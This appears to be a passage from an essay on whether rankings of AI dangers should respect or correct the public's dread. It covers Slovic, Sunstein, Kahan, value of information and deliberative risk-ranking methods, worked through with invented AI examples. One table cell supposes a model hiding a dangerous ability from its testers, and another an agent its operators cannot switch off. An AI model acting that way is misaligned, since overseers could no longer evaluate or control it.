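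Extending a premium to larger disasters is just as doubtful. The 1.18 from the rail surveys could mean that the premium keeps growing with the death toll, as it does in the formula, so that each death in the pandemic counts about double. It could also mean that people add the same 18% to any large accident, in which case the pandemic scores 1,180 and health advice still scores higher. The surveys fit both readings because they covered nothing larger than a train crash.

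The kind of hazard matters too. Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion in 2006 when they asked about nuclear accidents that could kill thousands of people. A biological attack is more like a nuclear accident than a car crash, so this may be the most relevant of the 19 results. But participants focused on how many people an accident would kill and paid little attention to its probability. That looks like probability neglect, which a ranking should not copy because it is a mistake about the risk rather than a value.

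Judgements about blame might also change. People in Rheinberger's experiment held the authorities responsible for frequent small accidents and saw rare large ones as random. They would be unlikely to see an attack as random if an AI company had tested the model and released it anyway. People with official responsibility may also see large disasters differently. Philippe Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among the 22 senior French administrators they studied in 1991, but these officials were in charge of local safety and may have been thinking of their duties. In a 2012 Swedish study, the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths, while administrators were evenly divided.

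Only one of the 19 results involves millions of deaths. The review attributes it to Sunstein, whose 2007 book compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200. The expected deaths are equal, and the review records people's choices as catastrophe accepting. Sunstein would give priority to preventing the larger disaster, because losing two-thirds of the American population would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. People who choose otherwise may have considered this and disagreed, but psychic numbing would produce the same answers.

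Sunstein's reason holds even without a special dislike of large numbers, because a disaster on that scale could destroy courts, hospitals and food supplies, and people would go on dying afterwards. Those deaths belong in expected harm, and counting them can change a ranking without any exponent. In the AI example, if the collapse of hospitals after the pandemic killed another 500,000 people, the pandemic's expected deaths would rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year, level with health advice. Raising a from 1 to about 1.03 would have the same effect, but an assessor can check an estimate of deaths from overwhelmed hospitals against records of past epidemics.

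## Should a ranking of AI dangers respect dread or correct for it?

A ranking should partly respect dread and partly correct for it, because dread combines several judgements that deserve different treatment. People may dread a danger because it falls on those who never agreed to it, which is a moral objection that expected harm leaves out. They may also think the danger is ten times more likely than it is, and an assessor who copied that mistake would neglect other dangers and let people die from them. Psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about how much of the public's fear is moral judgement and how much is error.

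### A richer idea of risk or a mistaken one?

Paul Slovic holds that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, because it includes consent, control, fairness and future generations as well as deaths. He wants each side to respect the other's insights. His studies in the late 1970s catalogued the public's mistakes, and he later thought this early work had been too harsh on the public. Although he changed his mind about what the findings meant, mistakes such as vastly underestimating deaths from diabetes were still factual errors, not expressions of value.

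The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette bases a similar position on rights. In her review of Cass Sunstein's 2002 book *Risk and Reason* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that people may choose to eat badly and skip exercise, but a polluter has no right to impose waste on them just because it kills fewer people than their own habits do. She accepts that lay people often get probabilities wrong, but says they disagree with experts for other reasons. They distrust official estimates, doubt that the benefit is worth the risk, or object that nobody will fully compensate them. On compensation, she cites the legal limit on American nuclear companies' liability, which she says excludes 98% of the losses from a worst-case accident. She considers cost-benefit analysis necessary but not sufficient, and wants public deliberation alongside it.

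Sunstein thinks much of the disagreement between experts and the public comes from the public's mistakes. He argues that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". He objects that researchers gave Slovic's participants the list of qualities of dread, and that people would probably give bad ratings on it to anything they already feared. In one of Slovic's surveys, smoking ranked ninth of 90 hazards and marijuana 85th. It is hard to see how smoking could be so much less voluntary or fair than using marijuana. A simpler explanation is that people thought smoking killed far more users.

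Sunstein also uses an example from the social scientist Howard Margolis. Parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed schools for weeks, the parents turned against it. The asbestos was no safer than before, but the parents could now see how much removing it would disrupt their lives. Their objection to asbestos may still have been real, since people can care about something and give it up when it becomes too much trouble. But an assessor who had ranked asbestos by the parents' first demands would have given it a priority that they soon abandoned.

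Slovic and Sunstein disagree less about values than they seem to. Sunstein accepts that government should pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause great suffering or mainly threaten children. He doubts that such concerns explain most of the gap between lay people's and experts' judgments of risk, and nobody has measured how much they explain. The old ratings of nuclear power fit both accounts, because lay people cared more than experts did about a possible disaster and also expected a far deadlier one.

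### Fear as culture, moral insight or harm

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks values and factual beliefs are harder to separate than Sunstein's principle requires. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, argues that people form beliefs about risk that fit their view of a good society. Those who favour free markets and firm authority tend to think industry is safe, while egalitarians tend to think it is dangerous. An expert who overrules such a belief therefore also overrules the view of a good society behind it.

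Kahan and others later tested whether more careful thinking would bring people closer to the facts. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), traces the experiment to his dispute with Sunstein. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) describes how participants saw a small table of invented results and said which conclusion it supported. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped a lot only if the correct answer suited the person's politics. Conservatives who saw figures showing that gun control reduced crime usually got the answer wrong, and the numerate ones did no better than the rest.

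Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that cultural influence on beliefs is a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to reason. People pick up beliefs from those around them, and an error with a cultural cause is still an error. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answer that worldviews shape experts' judgements too, and that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's judgements. But they concede that they "overstated" their position if they seemed to want respect for every culturally grounded belief, however wrong.

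Sunstein has the better argument about facts, because the right reading of a table doesn't depend on the reader's politics. Kahan's experiment does more to undermine the hope that people will correct their own mistakes by thinking harder. It also leaves the assessor with a practical problem, because someone who resents the power of large technology companies may rate every AI danger as severe. That resentment may be a good reason to vote for stricter regulation, but it doesn't help the assessor decide whether to test for biological weapons before fraud.

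Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation can reveal moral features of a risk that a count of deaths misses. For example, a patient who learns that a hospital tried out an AI system on her without asking may be angry with good reason, even if it did her no harm. Kahan (2008) similarly contrasts emotion as a source of error with emotion as a way of judging what an activity means. But anger about a false rumour feels just the same. An assessor can use an emotion as a clue and look for its cause. If the cause is a lack of consent, the assessor can give weight to consent directly, even when nobody is angry yet.

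Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, focuses more on how fear affects people than on whether it is accurate. He doesn't want perceived risk to determine regulation, but he wants regulators to count fear and anxiety as well as deaths and injuries, because they also make people's lives worse. He proposes measuring them in "fear-days", much as economists already measure headaches. An analyst would predict how many days of fear a rule would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price per day, based on interviews about what people would pay to avoid a day of fear.

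### Trouble in Happyville

Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, invented a town where these positions lead to different decisions. All 1,000 adults in Happyville believe that a natural substance in their drinking water may be causing cancer, and each would truly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The town's director of environmental protection has consulted the world's ten best risk assessors, including several who work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. All ten would stake their reputations on the substance being harmless. The director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened. Portney asks whether the yearly benefit of removing the substance is $1 million, zero or something in between.

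An economist who measures benefits strictly by what people will pay would value the treatment plant at $1 million and build it if it cost less. Sunstein would presumably put the health benefit at zero. He usually recommends informing people when their fear is groundless, but the director has already tried that. Sunstein might still approve the plant if the fear was doing enough damage.

Slovic and Shrader-Frechette would want to know why the residents distrust officials, since a history of cover-ups would make that distrust reasonable. Otherwise they would have little to object to, because nobody put the substance in the water, everyone drinks it, and everyone would contribute equally to removing it. They could support the plant simply because everyone who would pay for it has agreed. Roeser would have the director ask what caused the fear, which might be years of officials ignoring complaints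 about something else.

Kahan's theory explains less about a town where everyone agrees. But his research group has found that people are more easily persuaded by experts who seem to share their values. On that evidence, the director should stop making the case and let the campaign group's own assessors make it.

Adler would count the fear. If each resident worries on 150 days a year and interviews put the price of a fear-day at $2, removing the fear is worth $300,000 a year. The director should then build the plant if it costs $200,000 a year but not if it costs $500,000. However, counting fear-days would also favor a dummy plant that did nothing to the water, because it would relieve just as much fear for much less money, provided that nobody found out. The objection is that the director would be deceiving the residents, which the price of a fear-day doesn't include.

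Portney then changes the story so that the substance comes from industrial pollution, the $1,000 figure comes from a survey, and the polluter faces a lawsuit. Would someone who put the benefit at $1 million also make the polluter pay $1 million a year in damages, although the experts still find no evidence that the substance causes cancer? One can consistently let the residents spend their own money on a groundless fear and refuse to make someone else pay for it. Shrader-Frechette would have more to say about this version, because a company has now put something in people's water without their consent. A court could penalise the company for that without accepting that the substance causes cancer.

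Who pays for the tests also matters for AI. If frightened citizens fund an extra team to test for a danger that experts think negligible, they lose some money and nobody else loses protection. But if an assessor with a fixed budget does the same tests, it has less to spend on other dangers, and people who never agreed to that lose protection.

### Taking dread apart

An assessor can judge each part of dread separately instead of accepting or rejecting dread as a whole. A part that is a factual belief needs evidence, while a part that reflects a value may deserve extra weight unless expected harm (the expected number of deaths, injuries and losses) already includes it. The table applies this test to five qualities from the dread factor and two from the unknown factor.

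| Quality | Fact, value or both? | Does expected harm already count it? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | Both. Whether people know about a risk and can avoid it is a fact, and the importance of consent is a value. | No | A hospital uses AI to decide who gets a bed and doesn't tell patients. |
| Uncontrollable | Mostly fact | Yes, because harm that nobody can stop is more likely or more severe | Operators can't switch off an AI agent that runs a power grid. |
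| Unfair | Both. Who gains and who suffers are facts, and how much that matters is a value. | No, because it adds up harm without asking who suffers it | A bank's system wrongly refuses loans to one ethnic group. |
| Catastrophic | Both. The death toll is a fact, and minding deaths more when they come together is a value. | It counts the deaths but gives no extra weight to their coming together. | An attacker uses AI to start a pandemic. |
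| Threatens future generations | Both. How long the harm lasts is a fact, and how much later lives count is a value. | Only if the estimate covers later generations and gives them full weight | A government uses AI surveillance to make its rule permanent. |
| New | Fact | Newness adds no harm by itself. | A scammer phones in a cloned copy of a relative's voice. |
| Unknown to science | Fact | It averages over the possibilities but leaves out the benefit of finding out which is true. | Researchers don't know whether a model can hide a dangerous ability from its testers. |

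The term "involuntary" needs the most care. Sunstein notes that many people can buy food grown without pesticides, whereas smokers are often addicted and commuters may have no practical way to get to work except driving. He suggests asking whether people know about the risk and how hard it would be to avoid. By that standard, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has accepted a risk only if they know how often the chatbot is wrong and could easily have seen a doctor.

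In an analysis of arsenic in drinking water around 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency tested the effect of valuing the risk 7% more highly because exposure was involuntary and hard to control. An adjustment of that size would rarely change a ranking. In the earlier example, a unit of testing saved 100 lives from a pandemic, 30 from unsafe health advice and 20 from an attack on infrastructure. Adding 7% to the pandemic and the attack gives 107 and 21.4, so the order stays the same. The attack would need an extra 50% to equal health advice.

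Double counting is most likely with "uncontrollable" dangers. If operators can't shut down a faulty system, more people will probably be hurt, and a competent estimate of harm already includes them. An assessor who then adds weight because the public finds the danger uncontrollable counts the same problem twice. The estimate leaves out only people's dislike of depending on a machine they can't overrule, which is a reasonable concern about freedom but a much smaller one.

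Expected harm leaves out fairness, but taking fairness into account doesn't favour the most frightening dangers. Suppose two lending systems each wrongly reject 1,000 people a year. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other makes nearly all of them about members of one minority. The direct losses could be identical, yet most people would think the second system worse. Hardly anyone dreads either system, so a ranking would need to add points for unfairness rather than dread to place the second one higher.

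The extra weight for catastrophe has little support, because most surveys find that people don't value preventing deaths in one large disaster above preventing the same number of separate deaths. Extra weight for future generations is easier to justify, since estimates of harm often stop too soon. The experts in the Delphi study of AI risks judged only harm up to 2030, so a dictatorship that began in 2029 and lasted a century would have counted as little more than a year of harm. An assessor can deal with this by extending the estimate, but how much the lives of people not yet born should count is still a moral question that can't be settled by forecasting.

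Sunstein suggests that "dread" may mean little more than fear, or that people may have in mind the pain and suffering that come before some deaths. If they mean the suffering, an assessor can count it directly, as with cancer. That count would include a slow and painful death caused by a chatbot's bad advice, even if nobody had dreaded it.

### Why an unfamiliar danger may deserve more testing

People are right to think that a poorly understood danger deserves special attention. The best reason is that we can learn more by testing it than by testing a familiar one, even if it is no more serious.

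Suppose hospitals use two AI systems, each with an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. The older one has a long record and reliably causes about 100 deaths a year. The newer one is probably harmless, but there is a 10% chance it has a fault that will kill 1,000 people a year. Each system also saves 150 lives a year that would be lost without it. Without more testing, hospitals should keep both, because each saves more people than it is expected to kill.

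Testing the older system would tell hospitals nothing new, so it would save nobody. A perfectly reliable test of the newer one has a 90% chance of finding no fault, in which case hospitals keep it and nobody dies. It has a 10% chance of finding the fault, and then hospitals withdraw the system and lose the 150 lives it would have saved instead of 1,000. The average loss falls from 100 lives a year to 15:

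value of testing = 100 − (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 150) = 85 lives a year

Decision theorists call this the value of information. The two systems had the same expected harm, but testing one would save 85 lives a year on average, and testing the other would save none. A test that found a real fault only half the time and never raised a false alarm would save 42.5. If the newer system saved 2,000 lives a year, hospitals would keep it even with the fault, so testing it would save no lives if their only options were to keep or withdraw it.

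This argument supports prioritizing what scientists don't know, whereas the unknown factor also includes what the people exposed don't know. Participants in the 2013 study thought the gap in knowledge about vaccination was largely the public's. When scientists understand a risk but the public doesn't, better explanation will help more than further laboratory tests.

The extra priority should also shrink as researchers learn more. Once a good test has shown that the newer hospital system is safe, the system should drop down the list, even if patients still find it strange. Even when a danger is very uncertain, the next test of it can be worth little. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated by August 2026, so the company would learn less from repeating them than from designing harder ones.

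Evidence also can't settle every decision, because some risks are too uncertain. In the earlier example, testing for a pandemic was the best choice if the yearly chance of one was above 0.03%. Suppose experts can say only that the chance is between 0.01% and 0.1%. Christiansen and Hallsson argue that it is not the experts' job to choose among answers that the science allows, and that the public's view may help to decide between them. A cautious public could reasonably ask assessors to plan for the upper end of the range, but not for 5%, which is far outside it.

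### When experts are wrong too

Correcting the public's mistakes requires someone who knows the facts better. Shrader-Frechette, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points to work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that experts who lack data on how often something happens are as likely to err as anyone else. She adds that risk analyses are typically wrong by a factor of 10,000 to a million. Errors that large would be a good reason to distrust experts' reassurances, but they wouldn't make the public's fears more accurate, because the true risk could be far lower or far higher than the estimate.

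Experts also make value judgements before they calculate anything. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) uses AI to illustrate that an analyst can't work out from probabilities which consequences to include or why one harm should count for more than another. Data can't show, for example, whether California was right to leave scattered deaths out of SB 53, and the public has as much right to an opinion about that as any engineer.

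Christiansen and Hallsson limit their discussion to cases in which scientists agree about the risk. That assumption is fair for food colouring but poor for AI catastrophe, because safety researchers and academics disagree about whether people exaggerate the danger. An assessor can still identify some mistakes, such as the belief that a chatbot could supply enriched uranium. But an assessor who called it a blunder to expect human extinction, or to dismiss it, would be siding with one group of experts.

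### Whose dread counts, and who decides

Levels of dread vary across the public. Democrats and Republicans, for example, differ so much over how serious the risks of AI are that an average would describe neither party. Averages are particularly misleading when risks are unfairly distributed. If a lending system harms only a small minority, the average will mostly reflect the calm of everyone else. An assessor who wants to take account of fear should therefore report it by group and look closely at the people most exposed.

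Kahan and colleagues see these divisions as the best defence of Sunstein's programme, because expert cost-benefit analysis may keep the law out of fights over whose way of life it endorses. That works only if the losing side believes the experts are neutral. Americans deeply distrust the people who run AI companies, which suggests that company experts, at least, would struggle to convince the losing side of their neutrality.

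A democrat may also object that voters have a right to be wrong. Christiansen and Hallsson think government should ideally respond to what citizens would want if they believed the facts. But nobody can observe what they would want, so an official who follows what people say will copy some of their mistakes, while one who relies on cost-benefit analysis will miss some of their values. Christiansen and Hallsson also distrust wishes that would survive any change in the facts. If people still wanted to restrict a chemical after sincerely accepting that it harmed nobody, their objection would be to the industry rather than the risk.

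If an elected legislature orders tests for a danger that specialists think trivial, a public testing body should carry them out, because the decision belongs to the legislature. The testing body still has a duty to report honestly, so it should publish its own estimate of the danger and list the other tests it had to drop. Raising the estimate to match public opinion would deprive voters of the information they need to change their minds.

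Interested parties can also create fear on purpose. A campaign group may raise more money when people are frightened, and an AI company may welcome talk of its product's terrifying power because it makes the product sound valuable. Interested parties can also create calm, as tobacco companies did for decades. Troxell and colleagues warn that announcing a risk task force or an "ethics watchdog" can create a façade of concern for safety while the danger continues.

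A warning can be true even if the person giving it wants to frighten people, so the assessor still has to check the evidence. Deliberately stirred-up fear is a bigger problem for Adler's approach, which counts its fear-days the same as any others because the fear is just as unpleasant. Where the evidence for a danger is weak, money for extra tests might be better spent on having someone the frightened people trust examine the claim in public.

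## How can public values enter a ranking without importing mistakes about probability?

An assessor can ask people what matters to them without asking them to guess how likely a disaster is. Usually, specialists estimate the probability and consequences of each danger, and citizens who have read those estimates decide how much each kind of harm should count.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides the work in much the same way. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence for several days and make recommendations. Xiyue thinks assemblies are good at saying how much risk a society should accept and at judging afterwards whether officials respected that limit, but bad at diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy.

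Facts and values don't separate completely, though. Somebody has to choose which attributes of a danger citizens will see, such as its yearly deaths or how easily people can avoid it, and any attribute left out gets no weight. If specialists can give only a range for the yearly chance of a pandemic, and they show citizens just the top figure, they have already decided to be cautious on the citizens' behalf. Citizens may also know facts that specialists don't, such as what people do after a chatbot tells them a rash is harmless.

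### The Carnegie Mellon method

The best-tested way to organise this work comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) found in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that most earlier rankings described risks in ways that made them hard to compare, and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or reproducible. To test their own method, they invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks.

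Specialists first define the risks and choose the attributes. Later users of the method have limited their lists to 6 to 14 risks, because longer lists confuse people. They also try to match the list to the organisation that will manage the risks, which for AI might mean one item for each testing team. The specialists then write a summary sheet of about four pages for each risk. The first page is a table of the attributes, with low, best and high estimates where there is enough data. The rest explains how the harm happens, who is exposed and what anyone is already doing about it.

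Participants then spend several hours ranking the risks. In one version, the session runs like this:

1. Each person reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone, by overall judgement. This is the "holistic" ranking.
2. Each person ranks the attributes by importance. The organisers use the answers to calculate the ranking of risks that those priorities imply.
3. Each person compares the two rankings, thinks about why they differ, and ranks the risks again.
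4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
5. Each person makes a final ranking and is free to reject the group's.

The comparison in the third step is the most useful for exposing mistakes. Suppose someone puts an AI-assisted pandemic first, but also says that average yearly deaths matter most to them, and the sheets show more deaths from bad health advice. They may realise that they were picturing the pandemic too vividly, or that they care about something they forgot to rank highly, such as consent. The calculation doesn't show which explanation is right, but it prompts them to look for one.

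### How far people agreed

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, using the invented school. The holistic and calculated rankings matched reasonably well. The managers also ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This can easily happen because a risk that is bad in nearly every respect will rank near the top under almost any weights. Both kinds of agreement were weaker for a set of "high-variance" risks.

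Other researchers have used the method on real hazards. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in China in which five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards. In autumn 2012 Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis applied the method to American homeland security, with 26 members of the public in three workshops. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings, which would be 1 if everyone gave the same order.

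| Exercise | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| School risks, 218 risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Environmental hazards, China | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Homeland security, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Homeland security, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Homeland security, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Agreement rose every time, although the rise in the second homeland security group was small enough to be chance. People might have agreed more because they had learned the same facts or because they gave in to the group. In a regression on the homeland security rankings, the group's ranking had a weight of 0.66 in predicting a person's final ranking, and their own first ranking had a weight of 0.36. The risk managers' figures were similar (0.65 and 0.29), and both sets fit either explanation. Participants did say that different views were welcome in the sessions, rating this 5.2 out of 6, and their rankings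 followed the consequences listed on the sheets at least as closely at the end as at the start.

Research on discussion in general also suggests that reasons influence opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support people voice in a discussion strongly predicts how the group's opinion will shift, and more so when they justify it well. Novel arguments did not have that effect. But people can justify a false claim well, so this finding is only mildly reassuring.

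### Earthquakes before anthrax

The homeland security workshops come closest to testing whether informed people still put dreaded dangers first. Lundberg and Willis chose ten hazards, including natural disasters, accidents and terrorist attacks, and drew on more than 400 reports to write a sheet on each, covering 17 attributes. Twelve were consequences, such as deaths, economic damage and displaced households. The other five came from the psychometric tradition: whether people cause the hazard, whether individuals can control their exposure, how long the harm takes to appear, how well science understands it, and how uncertain the estimates are.

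| Hazard | Final order | Order by expected deaths | Ranks from the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Hurricanes | 2 | 4.5 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Tornadoes | 4 | 4.5 | 6, 6, 4 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5 | 2 | 3, 1, 6 |
| Terrorist bombing | 6 | 7 | 7, 5, 5 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 7 | 8 | 5, 7, 8 |
| Oil spill | 8 | 9 | 8, 8, 7 |
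| Anthrax attack | 9 | 6 | 9, 10, 9 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 10 | 10 | 10, 9, 10 |

Dread did not raise terrorism's position in the ranking. Anthrax and nuclear attack both ranked three places lower than they would have on expected deaths alone. Officials at the US Department of Homeland Security gave more attention to the frightening hazards than informed members of the public did. Of the six main threats and trends in the department's four-yearly strategic review at the time, four concerned terrorism and one concerned natural disasters.

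Participants gave the psychometric attributes some weight, but less than the consequences. Between 85% and 100% of participants said they had considered each consequence. For the other five attributes, the share ranged from 39% for delay to 69% for both human cause and control. When participants ranked the attributes by importance, the top three were the most deaths in a single event, average yearly deaths and serious injuries. Delay, scientific understanding and uncertainty came last.

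That last result shows that scientific ignorance didn't worry participants much. But ignorance also affects how much an AI assessor can learn from a test, which is a factual question, so a low rating from citizens is no reason to stop testing poorly understood dangers.

The participants disagreed most about nuclear terrorism, and their dispute was factual. Some thought an attack unlikely because only a state had ever used nuclear weapons in war. Others thought weapons always spread in the end. The sheet could not settle the dispute because its estimates for nuclear terrorism had the widest range of the ten. The same would probably happen with an AI-assisted pandemic. Where specialists can't narrow a probability, citizens will use their own estimates, and any mistakes in those estimates will affect the ranking.

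The workshops were also small. Participants, most of whom had answered online adverts, received $100 for five or six hours. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second sessions, and hurricanes rose from fourth to third to second in the groups' rankings. The researchers found no reliable sign of availability bias, but with 26 people they could easily have missed it. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares the method's rankings with those from a nationally representative survey that asked for quicker judgements, and reports that the method worked as intended. Since volunteers for a long workshop differ from survey respondents, deliberation may not explain all of the difference between the rankings.

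### The British Treasury's alternative

HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) gives officials a looser procedure. They commission an expert assessment of the risk and separately score public concern from 1 to 5 on six indicators: familiarity, understanding, fairness, fear, control, and trust in whoever manages the risk. They base the scores on sources such as interviews, focus groups and media coverage. Facilitators also ask people how concerned they are overall, before and after the discussion, in case the discussion changes their minds.

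These scores stay separate from the death toll. They should "inform but not constrain" decisions, mainly by helping officials choose a suitable remedy. If experts understand a risk and the public doesn't, officials can explain it better. If experts don't understand it either, they need to do more research. Where people distrust the managers, an independent body may be the best source of information. That advice fits AI well, because most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. Having outsiders run the existing tests might reduce that distrust more than running twice as many would.

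Specialists have the main say on whether a concern is valid. If people remain worried about a risk that the evidence suggests is small, HM Treasury recommends asking them whether the extra spending is justified, perhaps after showing them other uses for the money, including risks that the government has neglected. Hardly any poll about AI does this. The British procedure's weakness is that officials can record a high score for fear and then do as they like, and readers can't tell how much the score changed the decision. With explicit weights, readers could at least see how much the score counted.

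### What citizens have deliberated about since 2025

Informed members of the public do not seem to have ranked AI risk domains against one another in any published exercise since the start of 2025. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues compared 24 risks, but only experts took part. Citizens have mostly deliberated about policies and products.

The closest example is a Swiss assembly run by EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025. They heard from experts and politicians, identified eight clusters of issues, narrowed them to five and wrote 20 proposals. The five clusters were the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human-made from AI-made content, and responsible use, which included fighting cybercrime.

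These are areas of policy, so the list doesn't show whether the participants thought cyberattack was worse than job losses. Of 734 people surveyed before the assembly, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% about job losses. The assembly's five issues included work but not loss of control, although the participants did call for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. On average, they viewed AI more favourably by the end than at the start.

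Stanford University has run several deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they read balanced material, question experts and talk in small groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 poll, backed by six companies including Meta and Microsoft, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if users had to approve actions first. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll from a month earlier, in which 202 Americans and another 52 people from Colorado discussed that state's law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. That poll had control groups of 273 and 67 people.

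Stanford's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that after deliberating, fewer participants agreed that AI would make people less lonely, and more agreed that it helps people be creative. Participants learned some facts about AI but still struggled with technical ones, such as its tendency to make things up, which is a good reason not to ask them for probabilities.

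An older exercise, from June 2023, came closer to ranking dangers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* describes how 1,000 Americans ranked ways to finish a sentence about making AI safe for the public. They cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. However, the survey was online, and its list mixed dangers with remedies because participants could add their own statements.

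### How much weight would change the AI ranking?

The three invented AI dangers show how citizens' weights could affect a ranking. Health advice kills 1,500 people a year, the pandemic 1,000 on average and the attack on infrastructure 200. The first attribute is a danger's expected deaths divided by the largest of the three figures. The second, scored from 0 to 1, is how far the danger is imposed on people or falls on them unfairly. Health advice scores low on this because people choose to ask for it, though few know how often it is wrong.

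| Danger | Expected deaths | Imposed or unfair exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe health advice | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Attack on infrastructure | 0.13 | 0.7 |

If exposure has a weight of w, deaths have the rest:

score = (1 − w) × deaths + w × exposure

| Weight on exposure | Health advice | Pandemic | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
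| 32% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The pandemic ranks first once exposure has more than about 32% of the weight. HM Treasury calls a figure like this a switching value, the point at which a decision would change. If every citizen on a panel chose a weight between 10% and 25%, health advice would come first for all of them despite their disagreement. If their weights ranged from 20% to 50%, the assessor should publish both orders and say which weights produce each.

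Few people know what they mean by a weight of "32%". In this example, that weight makes the full step from 0 to 1 on exposure count as much as about 700 deaths a year, which citizens can think about more easily. Asking the question in deaths also avoids a problem with scoring each danger as a share of the largest figure. If the assessor adds a fourth danger that kills 15,000 people a year, the other dangers' shares fall to a tenth of what they were. The pandemic then overtakes health advice at a weight of less than 5%, although nothing about either has changed.

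Sensitivity analysis means repeating a calculation with other plausible inputs to see whether the result changes. If health advice should score 0.6 for exposure, because users don't know its error rate, the switching value rises to about 45%. If instead the yearly chance of the pandemic is half the original estimate, it rises to about 49%. If the assessor is deciding where to send the next unit of testing, the first attribute should be the lives that one unit saves: 100 for the pandemic, 30 for health advice and 20 for infrastructure. The pandemic then comes first at any weight. Citizens' values would affect only second place, which goes to infrastructure if exposure has more than 20% of the weight.

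Extra attributes can also count the same thing twice. Suppose citizens give exposure a weight of 20%, which leaves health advice first, and someone then adds "most deaths in one event" with a weight of 10%, taken from the weight on expected deaths. The pandemic scores 1 on the new attribute and the other two score close to 0, so the pandemic passes health advice, 0.77 to 0.76. But the million deaths were already counted in its expected deaths. The new attribute makes sense only for people who think deaths are worse when they happen together, and most surveys find that people don't think so.

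The homeland security sheets listed both average deaths and the most deaths in one event, to avoid limiting what participants could consider. Participants put both among their top three attributes. They may have been especially concerned about many people dying in one event, or they may just have cared about deaths, which the sheets listed twice. An assessor could find out by offering a direct choice, like the one between safety schemes in the London Underground study.

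### How these exercises fail

Whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. At the Harvard event about AI and extinction, where the co-author of a book on the danger spoke first, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, according to Kestin and Soares. In Lausanne, where the opening expert came from the AI centre that organised the assembly, participants became more favourable to AI. Neither shift proves bias. The Swiss participants rated the organisers' neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice what a speaker has left out. It helps to have outside groups vet the material, as Stanford did. A stronger check would be to give two panels briefing sheets by different writers and compare their rankings. For biological weapons, specialists can't publish the details citizens would need to judge how much help a model gives an attacker.

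Panels can also be unrepresentative. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered and 177 were willing to give up four days. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have been to university and less likely to be on the political right, and the organisers only partly corrected for this when they chose the final 40. Even a random panel of 40 has about a one-in-eight chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If a lending system harms that group, the panel may not include the people who best understand the unfairness.

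And often nobody has to use the results. OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the 2023 ranking, but not to follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports no evidence that Google DeepMind had asked the public what level of risk it would accept. In September 2026, Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* was still a campaign to include citizens' deliberation in international AI policy. The same month, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global assembly independent of both governments and AI companies.

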